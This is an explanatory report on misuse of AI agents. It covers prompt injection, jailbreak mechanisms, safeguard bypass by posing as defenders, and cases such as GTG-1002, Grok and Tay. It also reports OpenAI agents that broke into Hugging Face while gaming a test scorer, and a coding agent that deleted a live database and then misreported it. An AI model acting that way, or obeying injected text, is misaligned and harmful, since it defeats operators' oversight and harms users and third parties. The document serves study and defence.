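# Misuse of AI agents: diverting their objectives and attacking their systems

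## How an AI agent takes instructions and acts

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A tool is any other program the model can run, such as a web browser, a database search or a payment service. Businesses use agents for tasks such as writing software and answering customers. People also misuse agents, either by diverting them to goals that the people responsible for them never set or by attacking the systems around them. Understanding either kind of misuse requires knowing where an agent gets its instructions and what happens when it acts on them.

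Two definitions of an agent differ slightly but are broadly compatible. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a workflow if programmers set the steps beforehand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output and puts the result into the next prompt. The important consequence for security is that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, because each one depends on what the agent has just read.

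### A shop's customer-service agent

An imaginary online shop sells household goods and uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads email, looks up orders in a database, issues refunds of up to 50 pounds and posts public replies to reviews. This is an ordinary use of agents. Anthropic names customer support as one of two particularly promising applications, in which agents use tools to fetch order histories and issue refunds.

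| Tool | What the agent can read | What it can change | Whom it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Every message in the support inbox, with attachments | Nothing in the shop's records | Whoever wrote in |
| Order database | Names, addresses, purchases and delivery notes of all customers | Nothing (look-up only) | Nobody directly |
| Refunds | Whether a payment went through | The shop's money, up to 50 pounds a time | The customer who paid |
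| Public replies | Reviews and questions on the shop's page | What the page shows under the shop's name | Anyone who visits |

The database tool can open any customer's record, although a single conversation needs only one. If the shop writes the refund limit only into the agent's instructions, the limit is just one more sentence for the model to take into account. Building the limit into the refund software makes the software reject a request for 60 pounds whatever the model has written.

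### The loop

Suppose a customer writes that a £32 lamp she bought arrived broken. The steps below follow the message format in the *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave.

1. The shop's program opens a conversation with the system prompt, a block of standing instructions in plain English. Here it might tell the model to be polite, to discuss only orders and products, to refund damaged goods up to 50 pounds and to keep other customers' details private. A list of the tools goes in as well, with a description of each and the form that a request to it must take.
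2. The program adds the customer's message and passes everything to the model.
3. The model generates a message addressed to a tool, in this case the order database, with the order number in it. The model does not run the search itself. It produces a piece of text, and the shop's program reads the address on that text and runs the search.
4. The program appends the database's answer to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again. The input now holds the system prompt, the complaint, the model's own request and the order record.
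5. The model generates a request to the refund tool for 32 pounds. The tool pays, the program appends the confirmation, and on the next call the model writes the customer an apology and marks its turn as finished.

The program that does all this can be very short. In advice on testing tools, Anthropic describes it as a while-loop, code that repeats until some condition ends it, with alternating calls to the model and to tools inside. The loop usually ends when the model signals that it has finished. Operators commonly cap the number of rounds, and some have the agent pause at set points for a person's judgement. Without such a pause, nobody looks at the model's refund request before the tool pays it.

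### One stream of text

The shop's program labels every message with its source (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), so a customer cannot label her own message as a system prompt. The software then converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as a single long sequence. The labels remain only as more tokens in that sequence. At every point in the sequence, the model performs the same task of predicting the next token.

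In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the same fact. Because instructions and data share one channel, anyone who controls some of the data can try to insert an instruction into it.

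Each of the shop's order records has a field for delivery notes, where a customer may have asked the courier to leave a parcel with the neighbour. The model receives that note in the same sequence as the shop's rule about refunds. A note worded like shop policy would arrive in the same way, and whether the model acted on it would depend on the model's training and the surrounding text. Database programmers have a stronger safeguard, called the parameterised query. The programmer supplies the command and the customer's text separately, and the database engine can never run the text as a command.

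Companies that make models train them to distinguish instructions they should follow from other text. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own rules first, then those of the business that deploys the model, then those of the person using it. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default. Under this ranking, an agent can learn from a courier's email that a parcel is late, but it should not treat a demand for a refund in the same email as an instruction. However, OpenAI also states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document that sets out this ranking. A ranking that a model has learned is a tendency, perhaps a strong one, so it cannot rule out a 60-pound refund the way a limit in the refund software can.

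An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions it finds in an email or a record. A customer may reasonably ask it to follow the return steps in a courier's message, for example, and OpenAI's rules allow a higher-ranking instruction to give such text authority. The model therefore has to judge whether each sentence counts as an instruction and whose instruction it is.

### Who can write into the stream

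The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its purpose and limits, in this case the shop. The operator writes the system prompt, picks the tools and describes them to the model. It can also insert almost any other message, including made-up text that looks like the model's own earlier replies.

The *user* is the person who gives the agent tasks within the operator's limits. The customer with the broken lamp is a user. She can write requests and attach files, and she may not know that a system prompt exists. Her aims may differ from the shop's, as OpenAI points out about users in general.

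An *outsider* is anyone other than the operator or user who can place text or data where the agent will read it. The courier whose notices arrive in the inbox is an outsider, and so is a supplier, a sender of junk mail or anyone who writes a review. Most outsiders mean no harm and don't know that an agent will read what they wrote.

Terms vary between companies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of the values it wants its models to have, also uses "operator" and "user", while OpenAI calls the operator a "developer". In this report, the developer is the company that trains the model. It shapes the agent mostly through training, though OpenAI may also insert system messages that the operator does not see. Vassilev and colleagues instead classify attackers by their capabilities. An attacker with "query access" can put questions to the model, and one with "resource control" can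 alter the documents or web pages that the model will take in. The first corresponds roughly to a user and the second to an outsider.

These are roles, and one person can hold several. When the lamp customer emails her complaint, she is a user. If she also posts a review and the agent reads it while helping someone else, the review is an outsider's text. The message labels do not always show which role a text came from. In OpenAI's format, the "user" label is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a program may paste a stranger's email into a message with the same label as a customer's request.

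### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Hostile input* is text, images or data that someone creates to make an agent act against its operator or user. Two terms for it are common in the literature, and writers do not always distinguish between them.

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer or operator has forbidden. For example, a customer jailbreaks a shop's agent by getting it to write an abusive poem as part of a role-play.

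In a *direct prompt injection*, a user types hostile input that the model treats as an instruction with more authority than the user has. For example, a customer might pose as a shop's management and get the shop's agent to drop its rule that only damaged goods qualify for a refund.

An *indirect prompt injection* is hostile input that an outsider plants in material the agent reads and that the model treats as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a recruiter's model approve the applicant instead of scoring the CV.

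A jailbreak is defined by its result, forbidden output, while a prompt injection is defined by how the model interprets the input, so a single message can be both. Direct and indirect injections differ in who carries them out and, often, in who is harmed. In a direct injection, the user works against the operator or the developer. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in many cases the user is the victim of an indirect injection. For example, a user might ask for help with a parcel, and the agent might do something else with her data.

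### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Hostile input also works on chatbots without tools, but they only produce text, and a person then decides what to do with it. An agent's output becomes an action. OpenAI warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. To gauge the risk, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. In the shop's case, a stranger could look up any customer's address, pay out refunds 50 pounds at a time and write on the public page in the shop's name.

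An agent also reads material that nobody has vetted. The shop's staff can check the system prompt before they switch the agent on, but the rest of what the agent reads arrives while it works, from whatever the inbox, the database and the review page contain at that moment. The agent may well be the first to open an email. Because the program sends the conversation back to the model on every round, a hostile sentence that enters at the second step can still be there at the tenth, so a long task gives it many chances to take effect.

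Some agents store notes and load them into later conversations. Suppose the shop's agent keeps a short note on each customer. If an outsider used an email to get a sentence into one of these notes in March, the agent would load it again in June. The email would be long gone, and the sentence would look like part of the agent's own records.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has traditionally named three properties that a system should keep under attack, and they apply to agents as well.

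Confidentiality means that protected information reaches only the people entitled to it. The shop's agent breaks it by telling one customer where another lives.

Integrity means that data stay correct and the system does what the people in charge of it intend. For AI systems, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform badly on its intended objectives and to produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. Two small examples are a refund for a lamp that never broke and a public reply that recommends a fraudulent website.

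Availability means that people can use the system when they need it and get a timely, dependable answer. An email that made the agent look things up endlessly would harm availability if other customers had to wait, even if no address leaked and no money left the shop.

One attack can break several of these properties at once. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack combining integrity and privacy violations, in which the attacker makes the model gather information about its user and then leak it. At the shop, a planted email might divert the agent from a customer's question about a late parcel, a loss of integrity, and make it post her address on the review page, a loss of confidentiality.

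## The two kinds of misuse and how to tell them apart

*Objective diversion* means making an agent pursue an end that its operator or user did not set or has forbidden. An *attack on the system* is misuse meant to take protected information from the agent's system or to stop or degrade its service. The two kinds can overlap. The planted email that makes the shop's agent post a customer's address is both, because the sender redirects the agent and private data leaves the shop. The definitions therefore need careful wording before anyone can use them to sort real incidents.

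A user's goal counts as one set for the agent if it falls within the operator's limits. For example, a customer who asks a shop's agent whether a lamp is safe in a bathroom isn't diverting it, because she is asking about a product, even though the shop never listed that kind of question. Operators must also follow the developer's rules, as in OpenAI's ranking of instructions. An operator that gets around those rules to use a model for something the developer has forbidden is also diverting it.

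The agent's system consists of the model, the system prompt, the tools, the accounts and machines they run on, and any data the operator or user has given the agent access to. Somebody else's computer is not part of the system just because the agent can connect to it over the internet.

An attack must also be deliberate. A customer who accidentally slows the agent down for everyone by pasting in a 300-page manual has caused a nuisance but hasn't attacked it. Diversion requires a person to cause it. An agent that strays from its objective on its own may do just as much damage, but nobody has misused it.

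### Three questions

1. Whose objective did the perpetrator displace?
2. What did the perpetrator take or stop?
3. To whom did it belong?

If the perpetrator displaced an objective of the operator, the user or the developer, the incident involves diversion. If the perpetrator deliberately took information or stopped a service, and that information or service was part of the agent's system, the incident is an attack on the system. Where both are true, diversion is usually the means and the attack the end, and it makes sense to name both. Here are six things that could happen at the shop:

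| Incident | Objective displaced | Taken or stopped | Owner | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer gets the agent to post an abusive poem | The shop's | Nothing | None | Diversion |
| A customer talks the agent into a refund for a lamp that never broke | The shop's | £32 | The shop | Diversion |
| A customer has the agent write scam emails to strangers | The shop's | Nothing from the shop | None | Diversion |
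| An outsider's email makes the agent send him customers' addresses | The shop's, and that of the user it was helping | Addresses | The customers, in the shop's keeping | Attack, by means of diversion |
| A stranger copies the order database through an unprotected connection | Nobody's | Addresses | The customers, in the shop's keeping | Attack |
| Someone sends 50,000 ordinary-looking questions overnight | Nobody's | The agent's service | The shop and its customers | Attack |

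The refund is the most debatable of these cases. The shopkeeper would call it theft, and a court might agree. It counts as diversion here because an attack, as defined above, concerns information and service, and because the customer gets her money by getting the agent to do its ordinary job wrongly. The definition of an attack could reasonably include money, but that would put most refund fraud in the same category as database theft.

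An attacker can misuse an agent without diverting it, as the copied database and the flood of questions in the table show. In both cases, the agent does what the shop asked of it, or does nothing at all, but the shop still loses its customers' data or its service. Training the model to recognise hostile instructions would not have helped, because neither attack used any.

### The four attacker objectives in the NIST taxonomy

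Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) by the attacker's objective. Three of the four objectives they list match the traditional security properties of availability, integrity and confidentiality.

- *Availability breakdown*: disrupting other people's use of the system.
- *Integrity violation*: making the system serve the attacker's objectives instead of its intended ones.
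- *Privacy compromise*: gaining unauthorised access to restricted information in the system. This may be training data, the model's design, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or documents that the model consults.
- *Misuse enablement*: deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as a system prompt or safety training.

The first three also apply to predictive AI, such as a program that recognises road signs, but the fourth applies only to generative systems. Vassilev and colleagues define it without saying which uses are bad, because developers forbid different things, but the techniques for getting round their restrictions are often the same.

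Misuse enablement and integrity violation correspond to objective diversion, in which the attacker wants the agent to do something. Availability breakdown and privacy compromise correspond to an attack on the system, in which the attacker wants to disable the system or get something out of it.

Misuse enablement and integrity violation still differ in who is deceived. The customer who gets the shop's agent to write an abusive poem knows what she is getting. A planted review that makes the agent recommend a fraudulent website deceives other customers, who believe the agent because it speaks for the shop. Vassilev and colleagues warn that integrity violations let attackers exploit such trust.

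One attack that Vassilev and colleagues file under integrity does not fit the mapping neatly. In this attack, someone manipulates an agent's tool calls to compromise the software behind it, for example by making it run the attacker's own database commands. Whether this is diversion or an attack on the system depends on what the commands do. If a customer at the shop used them to mark her unpaid order as paid, that would count as diversion. If she used them to copy the customer list or delete the order table, she would be attacking the system, in a different way in each case.

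Knowing which technique someone used is also very little help in identifying which kind of misuse took place. In the taxonomy's index, direct prompt injection appears under all four objectives, and indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy.

### Longer lists

Security researchers and companies have published much longer lists of what can go wrong with agents. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", names seven attack goals and divides them into outcomes, which do the damage, and enablers, which give the attacker more leverage. The outcomes are stealing data, using up resources and committing fraud. The enablers are gaining extra privileges, leaving a hidden way back in and tampering with components before the operator installs them. Subverting the agent's integrity can be either.

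Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, adds seven entries to an earlier list, based on a year of attacks by the company's own testers on deployed agents. One entry is goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task quietly change the agent's ultimate goal. Microsoft added it because the old list did not sufficiently separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting its goal. Most of the other new entries describe ways to compromise an agent, such as on-screen text that a person would overlook but an agent reads.

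*Evolving With Agentic Risk*, from the networking and security company Cisco, merges prompt injection and jailbreaks into one category, also called goal hijacking, because researchers disagreed about how to classify difficult cases and the overlap made detection software less reliable. It separates goal hijacking from *goal drift*, in which an agent takes up a materially different objective without an identifiable outside instruction. Cisco classifies the event as hijacking if the new direction came from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a doctored document.

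| List | Objective diversion | Attack on the system | Ways in and footholds | No perpetrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation; misuse enablement | Availability breakdown; privacy compromise | Supply-chain attacks | Not covered |
| Dehghantanha | Integrity subversion; fraud | Data theft; resource abuse | Privilege escalation; persistence; supply-chain compromise | Not covered |
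| Microsoft (the seven new entries) | Goal hijacking | Disclosure of the agent's capabilities and design | Supply-chain compromise; false claims of authority between agents; visual attacks; contaminated sessions; plugin abuse | None among the seven |
| Cisco (the revised parts) | Goal hijacking | None among these parts | Kept as techniques below the main categories | Goal drift; excessive agency; reward hacking |

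The placements are approximate. Fraud, for instance, is under diversion for the same reason as the refund. Still, these lists are long largely because they mix ends with routes. Supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with a plugin, a model or some other part that the operator gets from elsewhere, appears in three rows, and in each it could be used either to redirect an agent or to rob its owner. Any of Dehghantanha's five classes of adversary (an ordinary outside attacker, someone who supplies content, someone who tampers with components, an insider, and whoever controls a compromised service) could likewise pursue either end.

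The two-way division helps explain what happened and who lost what, but it leaves out a lot. An engineer securing the shop's agent needs to know what routes and footholds attackers can use, and the longer lists are better for that.

### When diversion serves theft

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal a user's login details and code and send them to the attacker. The user had set the agent a programming task, and the attacker replaced that objective with another. Because the attacker also took login details and code that belonged to the user and that the agent could access, the case is an attack on the system, carried out by diverting the agent.

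One way to identify the perpetrator's goal is to ask which steps he would have skipped if he could. The thief would not have bothered with the agent if he could have downloaded the login details from an open folder. Someone who wants the shop's agent to insult people in public cannot skip the agent, because its misbehaviour is his goal.

An attack on the system can also come first and serve to divert the agent. Microsoft's testers often began by extracting details of an agent's tools and internal design, sometimes simply by asking for them, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on what they learned. Those details are the operator's protected information, so taking them is a small attack on the system. If the tester then uses them to redirect the agent, the incident involves both kinds of misuse, and a report that gave only one label would omit either the theft or the diversion.

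### People who turn an agent on other people's computers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Human operators chose the targets and used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to find weaknesses, break in and take data. By Anthropic's account, the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. These figures are summarised in a client memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive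 tests.

The campaign was objective diversion. Anthropic supplies Claude Code and sets its limits, so it is the operator, and the attackers were users who replaced its objective with one it forbids. They also took data, but it belonged to the organisations they broke into and was never part of the agent's system. They used the agent to attack those organisations' systems, and those attacks would have been the same crimes with other software.

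*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account, saying that current agents could not perform such feats. The article also notes that only a few of the dozens of attempts succeeded and that Anthropic published too little detail for anyone to evaluate its claims fully. These are fair objections to the claim that the agent worked almost alone, but they don't affect the classification, which depends only on the fact that people directed the agent and that its operator had forbidden what they did. The campaign is also no longer an isolated report. A public index entry for a September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic has tags for dozens of other groups.

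The second case is harder because little is known about it. On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026), the agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in, and then looked for flaws in the application on its own. After finding one, it could alter personal data and open invoices. This account comes from the breached organisation, and the AEPD had not yet analysed it. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the AEPD identified neither the organisation nor the model.

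The agency says a third party apparently used the agent as an "instrumento" (instrument) to link the stages of the attack. In *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, Muncaster (2026) reasonably infers that the agent did not go off course by itself. He quotes Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse, who thinks the attacker must have jailbroken the model or otherwise bypassed its safeguards. If he is right, this was the same kind of diversion as GTG-1002.

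But Phillips is guessing. The attacker may have built the agent himself on a model that anyone can download and strip of its restrictions. In that case he was both operator and user, and if no developer's rules restricted him, he did not displace anyone's objective. The incident would then be an ordinary break-in with a new tool, and neither kind of misuse defined here would apply. The agency made the related point that using a particular model does not mean that the model or its provider's infrastructure has been compromised.

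### Break-ins that no human directed

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. By Cisco's account, they coordinated through an unauthorised message board, bypassed network controls and compromised part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents recognised that this was out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored the test.

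For Hugging Face this was certainly an attack, but it was not misuse in the sense used here, because nobody had redirected the agents from the objective people had set. Cisco classifies the incident as a combination of *reward hacking*, in which an agent pursues the appearance of success, and *excessive agency*, in which it goes beyond its authority. Cisco also classifies an earlier accident as excessive agency. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing, then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible.

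The distinction matters for preventing the next case, even though the damage looks the same from outside. Filtering hostile input would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were not acting on any. Limiting which machines they could reach might have prevented it, and such limits also help against misuse. Cisco likewise separates drift from hijacking because the two need different controls.

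The two kinds of misuse are sometimes hard to tell apart. An investigator has to check everything an agent read to establish that no outside instruction caused its behavior, and a long task may include thousands of messages. A finding of "no identifiable external instruction" can therefore mean that nobody has found the instruction yet.

### Sorting by whose agent it is

Gardhouse and colleagues classify misuse differently. In their first category, malicious actors deploy agents for harmful purposes, as in the GTG-1002 case. In their second, malicious actors hijack agents that other people operate, usually to get sensitive information, as in the Antigravity case.

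This division is natural for lawyers because it starts from the wrongdoer's relation to the agent. It groups GTG-1002 with the Spanish breach whichever model the Spanish attacker used, so nobody has to find out whether a developer's rule was broken. It also separates cases by who might have intervened. The developer can refuse access to a hacker who wants to run his own agent, while a shop whose agent might be hijacked can limit what that agent can reach.

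Some of the shop's troubles don't fit these two categories well, however. The customer with the abusive poem didn't deploy the agent, and she hasn't really hijacked it to get at valuable resources. Someone who floods the agent with questions doesn't take control of anything. The hijacking category also covers both a planted email that makes the agent praise a rival's lamps and one that empties the customer database, although the shop would respond to them very differently.

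Dividing misuse by objective and system has the opposite weakness. It separates the praise from the empty database, but it groups a state-backed espionage campaign with a rude poem, because in both, users get an agent to do what its operator has forbidden. Anyone who calls both "diversion" should also say who was hurt and how badly.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out a case that fits more than one of their categories. An attacker hijacks an agent that an AI company uses internally, has it steal the company's model, and then runs the stolen model for other purposes. The attacker carries out the theft, an attack on the system, by diverting the agent. Running the stolen model is deployment of an agent for harm, and if the attacker has removed the developer's safeguards, no later request will need a jailbreak. It is better to label each stage of such a case than to look for one label for all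 of it.

### What the label changes in law

A customer who gets the shop's agent to write an abusive poem has probably broken terms of use. The customer will likely face a closed account or, at worst, a claim for breach of contract, unless the poem is itself unlawful, for example because it defames someone.

Computer crime law mainly covers access and interference. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Together, these offences correspond to the theft and disruption that make up an attack on the system. Section 3 also covers impairing the reliability of data, so it could apply to some diversions, such as a planted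 email that makes the agent falsify order records.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. The majority worried that a broader reading would turn every breach of a computer-use policy into a crime. On this view, using an agent for a forbidden purpose does not by itself amount to the offence of exceeding authorised access.

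A conversation with an agent can fall between these cases. Suppose a customer, using only the chat window the shop gave her, persuades the shop's agent to give her someone else's address. Under section 17 of the UK Act, her access is unauthorised unless she has the right to control it or has consent from a person who does. The agent is not a person, so its compliance can hardly count as consent, and the case against her looks fairly strong. An American court would have to decide whether the agent's ability to open the record made it open to her too, which *Van Buren* does not settle.

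GTG-1002 is easier to classify. Breaking into other organisations' computers is unauthorised access whatever tool the intruder uses, and deceiving Claude only adds a breach of Anthropic's terms. Agents that break in by themselves fit these offences much less well, because the offences require a person's knowledge or intention. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* notes that Anthropic has reported four occasions when its agents entered other organisations' systems in ways that could have got a human convicted.

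The label also affects what the victim must do. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty can apply when an agent leaks addresses, but not when it writes an abusive poem. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), is written for organisations that choose to process personal data with agents, so a shop should not expect to pass the duty on to the model's developer.

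### Who answers for the damage

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built around it, and the deployer that uses the system. The developer corresponds to the model provider and the operator to the deployer. A shop that builds its own agent may well be the system provider too.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act places the heaviest duties concerning misuse on developers of the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce those risks and to protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice gives the details and lists help with cyberattacks among the risks to assess, so a campaign like GTG-1002 is primarily the developer's concern.

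Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. That wording covers diversion as well as disruption. Article 9 also requires the system provider to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. A customer's role-play with a shop's agent would be an example if the agent were classed as high-risk, but it probably isn't, because the high-risk list concerns areas such as education and the administration of justice. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

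Deployers of high-risk systems are required to do much less about misuse. Article 26 requires them to keep logs, monitor the system, and take suitable measures to use it according to its instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the deployer decides which tools and permissions an agent gets and may have the greatest ability to control it. In the shop's case, the model's developer does not control whether the database tool can open one record or all of them.

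In American law, the question falls mostly under tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that people harmed by a product can sue any company in its supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. Providers could therefore be sued this way if courts treat agents as products. Some scholars favour this approach because users often cannot find or fix a defect. Providers can reply that they cannot foresee how customers will deploy an agent. Gabison and Xian recommend that providers and customers agree by contract how to divide the risk.

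Courts may instead treat an agent's work as a service and ask whether anyone failed to take reasonable care. Someone who delegates work can be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or for failing to supervise it. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful.

Diversion could make a practical difference here. An operator would probably argue that an agent following a stranger's instructions had acted outside the scope of its job, much like a delivery driver who takes the van to rob a bank. If that argument succeeded, an injured customer would have to argue instead that the operator had selected or supervised the agent poorly. In the shop's case, she could point out that nobody checked what the agent sent out and that its database tool could open every customer's record.

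## Users who turn an agent to offensive or forbidden ends

A customer who wants an abusive poem from a shop's agent controls only what she types. She has to get past the model's safety training, the shop's instructions, and perhaps a filter that checks the agent's input or output.

Sometimes a plain request is enough, as the shop may have written no rule about poems or the model may treat the request as a joke. If the agent refuses, the user can reword the request, invent a respectable reason, or just send it again, since the model's answers vary between attempts. She needs only one success, and each retry takes a few seconds.

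### Why safety training fails

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of them. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

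*Competing objectives* are goals from different stages of training that can conflict. They usually agree, because most instructions are harmless. But a user can write a harmful request that the model can refuse only by breaking another instruction that looks innocent, such as a rule about the form of the answer. Pretraining makes this worse, because few texts in the training data begin in a cooperative tone and then suddenly refuse, so a model that has begun an answer that way is unlikely to do so.

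Wei and colleagues checked that the conflict itself made the attacks succeed. One attack committed GPT-4 to a cooperative opening. When they replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. In a second attack, they reversed the rules discouraging refusal, and the model produced nothing forbidden on any request in the set.

*Mismatched generalisation* means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. For example, a model may read a minority language well because its pretraining data included many pages in it, but have learned nearly all its refusals in English. It may then refuse a request in English but answer the same request in the other language. Any skill that safety training did not cover can leave a similar gap.

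Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and on a larger set of 317. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96 per cent of the requests they evaluated. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because competing objectives come from what the developer trains the model to do, and a larger model has more abilities that safety training might not cover.

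Those three models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to combined attacks, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and saying that researchers still don't understand well why particular jailbreaks work. That caution seems right, because Wei and colleagues showed that the two ideas help people find attacks, which is good evidence for them but doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

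### Tay

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that talked to people on Twitter and learned from them. Users taught it to post abuse, though not through a jailbreak in this sense. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI system failures, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. That count includes all of Tay's tweets, not only the offensive ones.

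Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not explain. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users had asked Tay to repeat phrases, and that Tay did so and added the phrases to its vocabulary.

Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world example of *poisoning*, an attack that corrupts the data a system learns from. They note that Microsoft's software updated Tay in real time from its conversations. A jailbreak affects the conversation in which it happens, whereas a poisoned model can be abusive to people who did nothing to provoke it. Some of Tay's worst tweets may have been mere repetition on command, which is not poisoning, but Microsoft never published enough to show which ones were.

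Under this report's definitions, the users diverted Tay, and a flaw in its design made this possible. Microsoft accepted some of the blame, saying it took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

### Grok in May 2025: an altered system prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone on the social network X can tag its account in a post and get a public reply. xAI trains the model and runs the account, so it is both developer and operator. In three episodes in less than a year, Grok produced material that xAI disowned, for different reasons each time.

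On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. Wiggers (2025) reports in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* that it answered dozens of posts this way. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt early that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and "core values".

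Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Neowin (2025) noted that xAI did not name the person responsible. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

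The users did nothing wrong here, and some were asking about unrelated subjects. If xAI's account is accurate, this was diversion by an insider, because somebody with access to the system prompt overrode the company's objective. It also exposed a system flaw, since one person could apparently change the instructions of a very public bot without anyone's approval. But the account comes only from xAI. The posts would have looked the same if somebody with the authority to change the prompt had ordered the change, in which case it would have been the operator's own choice.

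### Grok in July 2025: antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the bot from replying in text. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content because the bot had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

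xAI and its owner explained the episode differently. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate, which makes it sound like diversion. xAI's apology of 12 July blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot with instructions. For 16 hours, it said, outdated instructions had told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. As a result, it echoed extremist posts. The apology gave the number of hours but not the number of posts.

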